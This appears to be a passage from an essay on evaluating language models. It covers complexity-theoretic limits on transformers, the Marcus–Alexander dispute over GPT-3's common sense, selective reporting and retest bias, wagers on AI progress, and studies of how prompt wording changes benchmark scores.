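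The proof is a reduction, which shows that solving one problem would also solve another that experts believe to be hard, in this case an NP-complete problem. One example, from Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for tens of thousands of others. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the engineer's learning method would provide one, so it almost certainly can't exist.

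Guerzhoy's *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) describes a gap in the proof. The original paper's introduction discusses examples of human behaviour, but the proof in its appendix allows the examples to come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows at most that no method can learn from every such source. People who build AI need a method that works on one source, human behaviour, which may have regularities that make it far easier to learn. Machines can learn to label photographs, although the same reasoning would rule that out if hardness in the worst case implied hardness for a particular source.

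To repair the proof, someone would have to show that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst case. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles. The proof would need a precise definition of "human-like", and it would have to account for each learning system favouring some patterns over others. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. His objection leaves the question open, so progress on particular tasks has to be measured.

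Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible because humans are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They dismiss rising benchmark scores as a product of contamination, flawed tests and deliberate optimisation. Those are real problems, but discounting a high score only removes evidence that a model has an ability, which is no reason to believe that a model can never have it. Their central claim is also about "open-ended" environments in general and, like Bender and Koller's "sufficiently sensitive test", does not specify a task that could be used to test it.

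### Proofs that depend on a conjecture

Many hardness proofs are conditional. They show that no algorithm can do a certain task quickly if a certain conjecture is true. The conclusion is no more secure than the conjecture, and in October 2026 several popular conjectures turned out to be false.

Attention compares each token with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Developers have designed alternatives whose computation grows more slowly than the square of the length. In *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024), Alman and Yu proved that some tasks, such as finding the most similar or least similar pair in a collection of documents, take quadratic time if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true. In that case, no faster design could do these tasks, though a standard transformer could.

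SETH is about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet every condition in a list. A condition might be "A is true or B is false or C is true". Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is the hypothesis that, even with three variables per condition, the time must grow exponentially, as 2^(cn) for some c above zero. SETH is the stronger hypothesis that, as the conditions get longer, no algorithm does substantially better than trying every setting.

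Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a note, written two years earlier, on why experts believed two similar conjectures. The first reason it gives is that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success, which the author concedes "is not mathematical evidence". The conjectures were thus impossibility claims supported largely by failed attempts, like Wunderlich's claim about the car wash, although in this case experts had been trying for many years.

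OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that refutes ETH and SETH. Fortnow explains OpenAI's in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, its running time is

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

For large enough n, this exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, which contradicts both hypotheses. Others soon published simpler proofs, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them. Earlier that month, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) had refuted the two conjectures in the note. The first was that finding three numbers in a list that sum to zero takes about n² steps, but Williams's algorithm takes n^1.9992. The second was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network takes about n³ steps, but her algorithm takes n^2.9995.

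Alman and Yu's theorem remains valid as a conditional statement, but its assumption has turned out to be false, so it no longer supports the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true. As Fortnow stresses, the consequences of ETH and SETH can hold even though the hypotheses fail, and a fast algorithm for satisfiability does not automatically provide one for comparing documents.

A weaker assumption, the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, might do instead. *When Shall We k Meet Again?* (2026) states it as follows: given n rows of 0s and 1s that are long enough, no algorithm can determine in substantially less than quadratic time whether any two rows have no 1 in the same place. If each row records which words a document contains, such a pair is two documents with no words in common, so the problem is closely related to Alman and Yu's. SETH implies this hypothesis, but the hypothesis can be true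 even if SETH is false, and Williams does not list it as refuted. Hardness proofs that need only this hypothesis can therefore still use it, although it has lost its best-known support. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) offers a newer hardness result for orthogonal vectors, limited to computations of constant depth.

The position of the main results in this dispute is now as follows.

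| Result | What it assumes without proof | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A limited-precision transformer that answers at once stays within TC⁰ | Nothing | Proved |
| Such a transformer cannot follow the five cups through lists of every length | TC⁰ circuits cannot do the task | Assumption open |
| No efficient method learns from every source that a computer can sample | NP-complete problems have no efficient solution, even with random choices | Assumption open; says little about human behaviour |
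| Faster alternatives to transformers cannot find the most similar documents | SETH | Assumption false; conclusion open |

The refutation of ETH also has no bearing on practical input sizes. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions of OpenAI's algorithm just tries every setting on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Lower bounds can be just as remote from practice. Even while experts believed SETH, Alman and Yu's theorem did not establish how large a collection of documents had to be before a faster model would start to fail.

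### Using a theorem against a test result

Suppose a chatbot gets 95% of 50-move cup lists right, and a sceptic replies that transformers provably can't do the task, so the model must have memorised the answers. Before accepting this, a reader should ask whether the theorem covers the system tested, including any steps it wrote and any programs it ran, and whether 50 moves is long enough for the limit to apply. The theorem may also rule out only perfect accuracy on every possible list, which a score of 95% doesn't contradict, and it may depend on unproved assumptions that no longer stand. The sceptic's argument fails on all four points. The model may still have memorised the answers, but the sceptic would have to test it on new lists to find out.

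Experiments can also provide evidence about which problems are in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest training a transformer on a problem that researchers believe is outside TC⁰. If the transformer then perfectly solved instances harder than any it was trained on, that would be a hint, though not proof, that the problem is in TC⁰.

A theorem can cover far more cases than any test. There are 120^20, or about 4 × 10^41, lists of 20 moves, and a benchmark samples perhaps a few thousand of them. Its score can't establish how a model will do on lists of 21 moves, or how next year's model will do. A limit like Merrill and Sabharwal's holds for every setting of a model's parameters, including those of models that nobody has trained yet. It also identifies which resource the model lacks. If the conjecture about the cups is right, a model with a fixed number of layers that answers at once must fail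 on long enough lists, however much training data it gets, but writing out the moves can help. A tester can check this by varying the length of the list and the number of written steps separately.

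## Hand-picked examples in the dispute over GPT-3's common sense

Most people who argue about language models rely on a few outputs that somebody picked because they were striking, rather than on a theorem or a large test. From 2020 to 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued this way with two bloggers, Gwern Branwen and Scott Alexander, about whether OpenAI's models had common sense. Both sides published their prompts, so readers can check how well the examples supported each side's claims.

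### Cookies, trophies and grape juice

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an idea often associated with John Locke, that intelligence can come from experience with almost nothing built in. GPT-2 had no built-in grammar or notion of objects or time, and learned only from 40 gigabytes of web text. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", and did well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Of five less prominent places, it got only Figueres in Spain right. For the Greek island of Mykonos, it answered "Creole". When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies and I'm like, 'Well, I can live with that, right?" For one cookie on each of four plates, it gave "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Marcus concluded that the experiment with Locke's idea had so far failed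 and that it was time to consider other approaches.

He also complained that GPT-2's admirers had hand-picked their examples. *The Economist* had published an interview with GPT-2 that seemed coherent, but for every answer it printed, it had left out four that were less coherent or less funny.

GPT-3 appeared that May. In August, Marcus and Davis (2020) argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review, that it had the same weaknesses. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. They printed six failures. In one prompt, "you" absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and can't smell it because of a cold. The prompt ended "You are very thirsty. So you drink it", and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, somebody stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wrote that this was a bad idea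 because the cigarette "kept falling on the floor", then described the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

Marcus and Davis concluded that nobody should trust GPT-3's advice, which is a claim about its reliability. They also drew a conclusion about its mechanism, that it "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

### Whether any prompt works

Gwern (2020) had a principle for such cases: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." It reads like a reply to the article but is older, since a commenter in *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a MetaFilter discussion, quoted it on 18 July. Gwern had found that when GPT-3 failed, some other prompt or setting nearly always worked, so the question was "whether any prompt works". Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. A critic should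 try several prompts and settings and examine where the answers go wrong before deciding that a model can't do something.

Marcus and Davis expected this argument and gave an example that supported it. When they rewrote the grape juice story as a question with two possible answers, a dangerous mixture or a safe one, GPT-3 chose "safe". But they objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will produce the right answer.

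These arguments are compatible because they concern different claims. Gwern argued that a correct answer to one wording can show that the model has the knowledge. Marcus and Davis were concerned with reliability, since a user who doesn't already know whether a mixture is safe can't tell which wording produced the right answer. The rewritten question was a poor example for either side, though, because it offered two answers and a guess would be right half the time. Later tests measured how much wording matters.

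Taken literally, Gwern's principle would also prevent anyone from ever showing that a model lacks an ability, since there is always another prompt to try. Gwern's own practice was more useful. To test whether GPT-3 could judge parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s), Gwern looked at the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. They stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many worked examples the prompt contained. A wrong answer can result from random sampling, but these probabilities didn't favor the right answer. That is good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't learn parity from examples in a prompt, though it doesn't show whether other methods would work, such as going through the string step by step.

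### How the examples were chosen

Marcus and Davis's article linked to a complete list of the tests they had tried, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Of the 157 tests, they graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The six failures in the article therefore came from a set with about as many successes as failures.

Summers-Stay had run nearly every prompt twice, once at a temperature of zero and once at 0.7 with some other settings changed. At zero, GPT-3 wrote that the cigarette butt got stuck in the lemonade glass, which Marcus and Davis graded a success, but the article printed the answer from the other run. For a prompt about a dining table too wide for a doorway, GPT-3 succeeded at 0.7 by proposing to take the table apart. The article printed the answer from temperature zero, which was to saw the top half off the door.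 So for at least two of the six prompts, GPT-3 had also given an answer that Marcus and Davis accepted. The printed failures were real, but someone who read only the article could easily think GPT-3 was unable to solve these problems.

Marcus and Davis had already filtered their prompts by trying them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropping those it answered reasonably. GPT-3's 45% is therefore its success rate on deliberately difficult prompts that a related system had already failed. They kept no record of the dropped prompts, so nobody can work out its success rate on all the prompts they wrote. Marcus and Davis were open about this, calling their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraging anyone from using the collection to measure progress.

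AI Dungeon was also a poor stand-in for GPT-3. Its developers had trained it further on adventure stories, and according to Gwern, its first reply to a custom prompt always came from GPT-2.

GPT-3's enthusiasts selected examples in the other direction. The forum post *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how users could rerun a prompt until they liked the reply and trim any text that spoiled it. They then shared only the interesting transcripts, and other people passed on the best of those. Gwern replied that bad prompts distort the picture far more than this selection does, and that "critics like to share bad samples even more".

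One remedy is to publish how many outputs were read to find each example. Gwern did this for poetry, reporting that it took 50 to 100 of GPT-2's poems to find one worth showing, but only three to five of GPT-3's once the prompt was right. Gwern still judged the quality, but the numbers give readers some idea of how often each model succeeded.

### Retesting only the failures

By June 2022 OpenAI had a newer version of GPT-3. In *My Bet*, Scott Alexander had predicted that the image generator DALL-E would soon stop making silly mistakes, and a reader had offered to bet against him. To explain his confidence, Alexander gave the new GPT-3 the prompts that Marcus had used against its predecessors.

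The new model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the grading was. It now said that the cookies came to 4 and that the person from Mykonos spoke Greek. Alexander then tried the six failures from the Technology Review article and scored the model 4.5 out of 6. In the grape juice prompt, the drinker now took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the taste. The model got half a point for the prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit, because it had him wear the bathing suit to court but added that this would not normally be appropriate. For each prompt, Alexander also tried a similar one of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's examples to the training data.

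Alexander thought some of the failures were Marcus's fault. GPT-2 and GPT-3 both continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". English is the more likely first language in Trenton, New Jersey, but Americans rarely tell each other that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess at the next word. When Alexander instead asked for such a person's most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English.

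Davis and Marcus objected that he was "tipping the scales", because retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline. The effect can be large. Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of answering any of 100 prompts correctly. The first fails about 50 of them. If the second is then tested on only those 50, it will get about 25 right, which looks like a rise from zero to 50%. It would also fail about 25 of the prompts the first got right, but the retest leaves those out.

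The 2020 list contains a case of this, since Summers-Stay ran the same model at two temperature settings. Of the first 21 prompts he ran at both settings, GPT-3 failed 13 outright at a temperature of 0.7 but passed 7 of those 13 at zero. In a retest like Alexander's, those 7 passes would have counted as progress, although the model had not changed. GPT-3 had also already solved two of Alexander's four clear successes on the Technology Review prompts, the table and the cigarette, in 2020 at the other setting.

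### The full rerun

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran all 80 prompts on the new version at a temperature of 0.7. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which they called "only a slight improvement". They also noticed that the new version wandered off the subject much less and made subtler errors, neither of which a count of successes records.

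This was a comparison of the kind they had warned against in 2020, and the numbers can't support a conclusion either way. If every test were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.45 × 0.55/157 + 0.50 × 0.50/80) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18, so the result is compatible with a large improvement and with a moderate decline. Detecting a true rise of 5 points with 80% power would take roughly 1,600 independent prompts for each version.

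Even 7 points understates the uncertainty about common sense in general. The 157 tests used only about 80 distinct prompts, and counting each prompt once raises the standard error to about 8 points. Many prompts also share a story with others, such as the four in which somebody has to eat soup without a spoon. A model that misunderstands the story may fail all four, so they provide less information than four unrelated prompts would.

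Another problem is that the 2020 total mixes two temperatures and the 2022 total has only one. The published grades for the same first 21 prompts show how much this can matter:

| Version of GPT-3 | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

The new version had four times as many successes as the 2020 run at a similar temperature, but only slightly more than half as many as the 2020 run at temperature zero. These 21 prompts are not a random sample of the list, 17 of them are variations on four stories, and the runs at temperature 0.7 differed in other settings. Even so, the results show that whether GPT-3 seems to have improved can depend on which 2020 run it is compared with.

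Davis and Marcus gave an example of GPT-3 getting worse. In 2020 it correctly answered that if six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven. The 2022 version answered five. The difference may be due to chance, since they report one run at a temperature of 0.7. A model that gets the question right half the time will produce a success followed by a failure in a quarter of all pairs of runs.

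Grading added more uncertainty. When Davis and Marcus reran the grape juice prompt, the model wrote that the drink wouldn't taste great but would probably be fine. They graded this as flawed, though they conceded that Alexander's version of the answer was clearly correct. In 2020 they had failed a story in which a diner tries to drink soup with his eyeglasses and then asks his neighbour to share a spoon. Their reason was that nobody asks for that in a restaurant, but the story was already unrealistic, since nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses. Graders who agreed on the rules beforehand and didn't know which version of the model wrote an answer would at least treat both versions alike.

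In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander reported giving Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against 63% for GPT-3. Those percentages match 11 and 9.5 out of 15, the number of prompts he had retested, so the gap was probably one and a half prompts, with a standard error of about 17 percentage points. The prompts were also ones that earlier GPT models had failed, and nobody had picked them for being hard for children. The figures therefore can't establish that GPT-3 was nearly as good as a five-year-old. But Alexander's main point required only that the child made some mistakes. She isn't missing a part of her brain, so mistakes like these don't prove that a system lacks whatever adults use to reason.

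### A bet that both sides expected to end the same way

Marcus did not think the retests addressed his main claim. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he had always regarded the examples as illustrations, and the roughly 150 tests a friend had run for him could support only "a pretty good hunch". He cared more about whether the general kinds of failure persisted, and he saw no sign that the systems had acquired a model of the world. Alexander agreed that better answers didn't refute this, since somebody could fix the worst habits of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, without making it intelligent.

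But the examples, like Bender and Koller's sums, have to count as evidence whether the model gets them right or wrong. If wrong answers about cookies were evidence that GPT-2 had no model of the world, right answers are at least some evidence that GPT-3 had one.

Marcus then offered to bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, which did not yet exist, he and Davis would find "lots of examples of failures" in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus called his offer a "sucker bet" that Alexander had "wisely declined".

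The bet could not have settled who was right. If both sides give an outcome a probability near 100%, seeing it happen favours neither. The bet also set no limit on the number of attempts, and two people who try 1,000 prompts in a day will find about ten failures in a model that is right 99% of the time. Such failures can be found even in far more capable models. Leading chatbots got the car wash question wrong in 2026, when models were refuting conjectures in complexity theory.

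Alexander offered five predictions instead, each with a probability. One was that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning (66%). Marcus thought "based on deep learning" was too vague, since it might cover a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen parts. He accepted two others, about the first AI that most people agree is general. Alexander gave a 34% chance that people will have deliberately built into it the kind of symbol manipulation that Marcus favours, and Marcus gave 80%. Alexander put the chance that building it will require any paradigm shift at 60%, and Marcus put it at 90%.

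Alexander gave a 66% probability to general AI arriving without added symbol manipulation, and Marcus gave 20%. If it does arrive that way, the result would favour Alexander's view by 3.3 to 1. However, they would have to wait for the result, and they would still have to agree on what counts as general AI and as a paradigm shift.

### What the money on a bet reveals

Marcus made a more precise bet in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they listed ten tasks based on standards that Marcus had proposed in two earlier essays. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

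Unlike the GPT-4 offer, this bet has a deadline, a threshold and someone to settle disputes. Brundage's side breaks even if the chance that AI does at least eight tasks is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%. Anyone who thinks the chance is lower should prefer Marcus's side, even an optimist who puts it at 80%. If Marcus wins, that will be evidence against Brundage's very high confidence, but it won't show that Marcus's reasons for doubt were right.

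The bet is still open. In early 2025, 54 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had given Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. By that November, 74 people had given him an 85.5% chance, according to a sidebar on another Metaculus question, *How many METR tasks will be completed before 2025?* (romeodean, 2024). Both forecasts predate the advances of 2026, so they are a poor guide to his chances now.

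Judges can still disagree about whether a system has done a task. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) avoids this by using an economic statistic. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in the United States grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession won't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance of winning to break even. But GDP measures what models can do only indirectly, since a model might be able to do most jobs while regulation or slow adoption holds growth below 15%.

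In the dispute about common sense, Marcus and Alexander could have asked a third person to write several hundred new prompts and keep them secret until GPT-4 came out. Each would have predicted GPT-4's score, and they would have set the threshold for winning between the two predictions. If their predictions had been the same, they would have learned that they disagreed only about what the performance meant.

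### What an example can support

A hand-picked failure such as "You are now dead" is enough to refute a claim of perfect reliability. In 2022, when people were excited about adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts, Davis added it to a question about when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. On his first try, GPT-3 produced a series of reasoning steps and answered nine months. This showed that the phrase didn't make GPT-3 dependable, but it didn't refute the finding that the phrase raised average scores.

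A hand-picked success can likewise prove an existence claim, though GPT-3's choice of "safe" over "dangerous" was too easy to guess.

Examples are also a good source of hypotheses. Marcus suggested that GPT-2 did worse on Mykonos than on Athens because fewer texts mention it. Somebody could test that on several hundred places by comparing GPT-2's success rate for each place with how often that place appears in the training data.

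The juice prompts suggest another experiment. The 2020 list has four versions of the story, identical except for what goes into the cranberry juice. At a temperature of zero, GPT-3 had the drinker end up in hospital after drinking bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and Marcus and Davis graded these answers as successes. But in the grape juice version, the drinker died. GPT-3 predicted harm whatever the liquid was, so the three successes may not reflect any knowledge about bleach or lotion. This supports Marcus and Davis's explanation that phrases like "So you drink it" lead GPT-3 to produce words about death. Gwern's advice on prompts suggests a different explanation. Writers usually include details for a reason, so a story that mentions a strange ingredient and a lost sense of smell leads readers to expect poison.

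To test the two explanations, an experimenter could put each of 50 harmful and 50 harmless liquids into the same story, then ask GPT-3 directly whether each mixture is safe to drink. If GPT-3 distinguished harmful from harmless liquids when asked directly but not in the story, it had the knowledge and was following the conventions of fiction. If it couldn't distinguish them in either case, Marcus and Davis's explanation would be more likely.

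## How wording and inputs changed GPT-4's scores on counting and multiplication

Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 about 80 prompts and ran each once or twice. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, improved on this by giving GPT-4 tasks with definite right answers and running them hundreds of times. They found that even 500 trials of a prompt established rather little about the task.

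### Mangoes and peaches

Ball and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave GPT-4 five tasks: counting how often a word appears in a list, finding the largest number in a list, finding the median, sorting a list, and multiplying two numbers. They generated random inputs with a program, so they could check every answer exactly. They ran 500 trials in nearly every condition and collected about 37,000 responses. Their prompts asked for the answer directly, without telling GPT-4 to work step by step.

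In the counting task, each list was a random mixture of two words. The basic prompt asked how many times "mango" appeared in a list of mangoes and peaches, then gave the list. Ball and colleagues compared this with three variations. They replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", they made mangoes 70% of the list on average and not 50%, and they put the list before the question. GPT-4 gave these percentages of correct answers:

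| Words in list | Question first (basic prompt) | Airedales and aspidistras | 70% mangoes | List first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 70.2 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 61.2 | 53.6 | 31.8 | 88.6 |
| 20 | 48.2 | 29.6 | 30.8 | 76.2 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.4 | 19.0 | 43.6 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 7.6 | 17.6 | 21.0 |

With 500 trials, the standard error of each figure is at most 2.2 points, so chance can't explain most of these gaps. On lists of 20, moving the question to the end raised the score by 28 points, and changing the fruits to a dog and a plant lowered it by nearly 19. Making mangoes more common lowered GPT-4's scores on the shorter lists and raised them on the longer ones.

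The same change could also have opposite effects on different models. Putting the list first raised GPT-4's score at every length, but it lowered a small Llama 3 model's score on lists of ten from 37.4% to 23.0%. On lists of 15, GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored about the same with the question first (61.2% and 61.8%), but GPT-4 scored much higher with the list first (88.6% and 55.6%). Depending on the prompt, a researcher could have reported that the two models count equally well or that GPT-4 is far better.

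The effects were just as hard to predict on the other tasks. Attaching a person's name to each number cut GPT-4's score for sorting 21 numbers from 88.3% to 15.0%, but raised its score for finding the median of 21 numbers from 35.9% to 65.6%. Ball and colleagues conclude that experience with people is a poor guide to which changes won't affect a model.

GPT-4 got every product of two-digit numbers right, 55.2% with three digits and 3.2% with four. Dziri and colleagues' argument about compounding errors offers one explanation for this decline. They had reported similar scores for three and four digits, so some results do carry over from one study to another. But the order of the numbers mattered. With a four-digit and a two-digit number, GPT-4 scored 80% in one order and 69% in the other, a gap that chance would produce about once in nine thousand times. With a five-digit and a two-digit number,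 it scored 48.4% and 40.6%. That gap is less convincing because Ball and colleagues compared five such pairs, and chance would make at least one of them look this unusual about 6% of the time.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Ball and colleagues connect these results with an error that the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973 and called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In Clark's illustration, which he took from Edmund Coleman, one experimenter believes that people do better on some task, such as spelling, with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite. In fact there is no difference. Each experimenter picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests many people on them. If the first happens to pick easy nouns and the second easy verbs, both can get statistically significant results that support their own theory. Both can also get the same result with new participants,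 because the words haven't changed.

Each experimenter learned about a particular list of words, but both wanted to know about nouns and verbs in general. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the conclusion applies only to the values tested, and random if those values are a sample from a larger population. The experimenters treated the words as fixed and then drew a conclusion about all words. Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among the people, or only among the words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should have, which is at least half the time for a test with a 5% threshold.

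In the counting experiment, the random lists correspond to Clark's participants and the prompt to his words. Suppose the true accuracy of a model varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of τ, and single trials of the same wording vary with a standard deviation of σ. If a tester tries W wordings n times each, the standard error of the average is

√(τ²/W + σ²/(Wn))

When a model is right about half the time, σ is about 50 points. Let τ be 10 points, which is modest given that two wordings differed by 28 points on lists of 20. One wording with 500 trials then has a standard error of √(100 + 5), or 10.2 points. Increasing the trials to 50,000 reduces this only to 10.0, because extra trials of one wording do nothing to the first term. Twenty wordings with 25 trials each also take 500 trials, but their standard error is √(5 + 5), or 3.2 points. The usual formula for the standard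 error includes only the second term, so Ball and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on the real uncertainty. (Mixed-effects models, which come up again in the dispute over school mathematics problems, estimate both kinds of variation together.)

The calculation assumes that the tester drew the wordings at random from the population of interest, but there is no complete list of ways to ask about mangoes. A tester can come closer to a random sample by sampling questions that real users typed, or by having several people write the prompt independently. The tester also has to decide which other details might affect the scores. Ball and colleagues give their temperature setting as 0.7 in one place and 0.9 in another, and by their own argument nobody can assume that this difference has no effect.

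### Formatting, scoring and newer models

A year earlier, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, had shown that a prompt's punctuation could matter as much as its words. On 53 tasks, they varied only the formatting, such as colons, spaces, capital letters, and whether the options had letters or numerals. For LLaMA-2-13B, released that year, accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 points between equivalent formats. In one example, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%. Gaps this large were unusual, and the median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats, across tasks and models, was 7.5 points.

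Sclar and colleagues also found real cases of Clark's thought experiment when they compared LLaMA-2-13B with the larger LLaMA-2-70B. When one model outscored the other by at least 2 points in one format, the other scored at least 2 points higher in another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 items.

Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests without letting the model write a reply. A program compares the probabilities the model gives to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B", and counts the most probable one as the model's answer. A model about to write "The answer is B" may give "B" very little probability as its first word. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried 12 prompt templates on seven models and scored the answers in two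 ways. With the usual method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a set of science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When the model wrote out its replies and another language model judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a set of mathematics problems, where the scoring program could recognise equivalent expressions, scores from the usual method were already stable.

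Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring. Their evidence supports this for average scores, but much less for individual answers. When people marked a sample of the replies, all 12 templates gave the same result (all right or all wrong) on only 73% of questions. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%. The average can still stay level, because switching templates loses a model roughly as many correct answers as it gains. Scoring can't explain the counting results either. Of GPT-4's 259 wrong answers on lists of 20 with the basic prompt, 248 gave a number that was too low.

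Newer models have largely overcome this sort of weakness. *The Position Curse* (2026) tested models on a slightly different task, counting all the items in lists of up to 20. Qwen3.5 models with only 4 and 9 billion parameters scored 96% and 100%.

But newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Some of their changes affected individual words, such as adding typos or extra spaces. The most damaging of these lowered scores by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal. Paraphrasing lowered scores by only 0.4 points for Opus but by 5.7 points for GPT-5. These figures are probably a little high, because they ran each version once and then picked the worst. Letting Opus reason step by step made it more accurate but hardly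 less sensitive. Its average loss from three kinds of word-level change fell from 2.8 points to 2.4.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models of late 2026 on 544 easy questions, in 136 sets of four closely related versions. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. It scored 97.5% when it had to answer the same question correctly four times running, and 92.4% when it had to do so on all four versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%, 87.8% and 63.0% on the same three measures. Trying related versions therefore exposed more of Astra's weaknesses than repeating a question did. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so their figures overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. A check found that only about 3% of the answers marked wrong might have been acceptable, so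 rigid scoring accounts for few of the failures.

### Which score to report

A tester who tries many prompts must still decide what to report. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) show in *The Wording Effect* how much this choice can matter. They reworded problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, and from two other benchmarks, with an average of about 20 rewordings per problem. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the GSM8K problems as originally written, 99.2% in at least one wording, and only 38.2% in every wording.

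The 38% figure counts only the problems that Phi-4 got right in every wording, so its score on any one wording could be much higher. A model with an independent 95% chance of success on each of 20 wordings would get all 20 right on only 36% of problems, and adding more wordings can only lower that number. Some of the rewordings may also be faulty. One problem that Phi-4 failed when it was reworded originally stated how much thinner one book is than another, but the part of the rewording that Thakur and colleagues print asks for that figure instead. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the rest of the rewording left the figure out. Thakur and colleagues used another language model to check that rewordings kept the same answer, but did not compare its judgments with human ones.

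The best score, the average and the range support different claims. GPT-4's results on lists of 20 mangoes and peaches can illustrate each of them:

| Claim | What to report | Result on lists of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do the task | Score with the best prompt | 76.2% |
| The model succeeds this often for ordinary users | Average over a sample of prompts that users write | 62.2% over two prompts, which are too few |
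| The model works however people ask | The whole distribution, including the worst prompt | 48.2% to 76.2% |
| One model suits a product better than another | Each model's score with its own best prompt | GPT-4 76.2%, GPT-3.5 33.0% |

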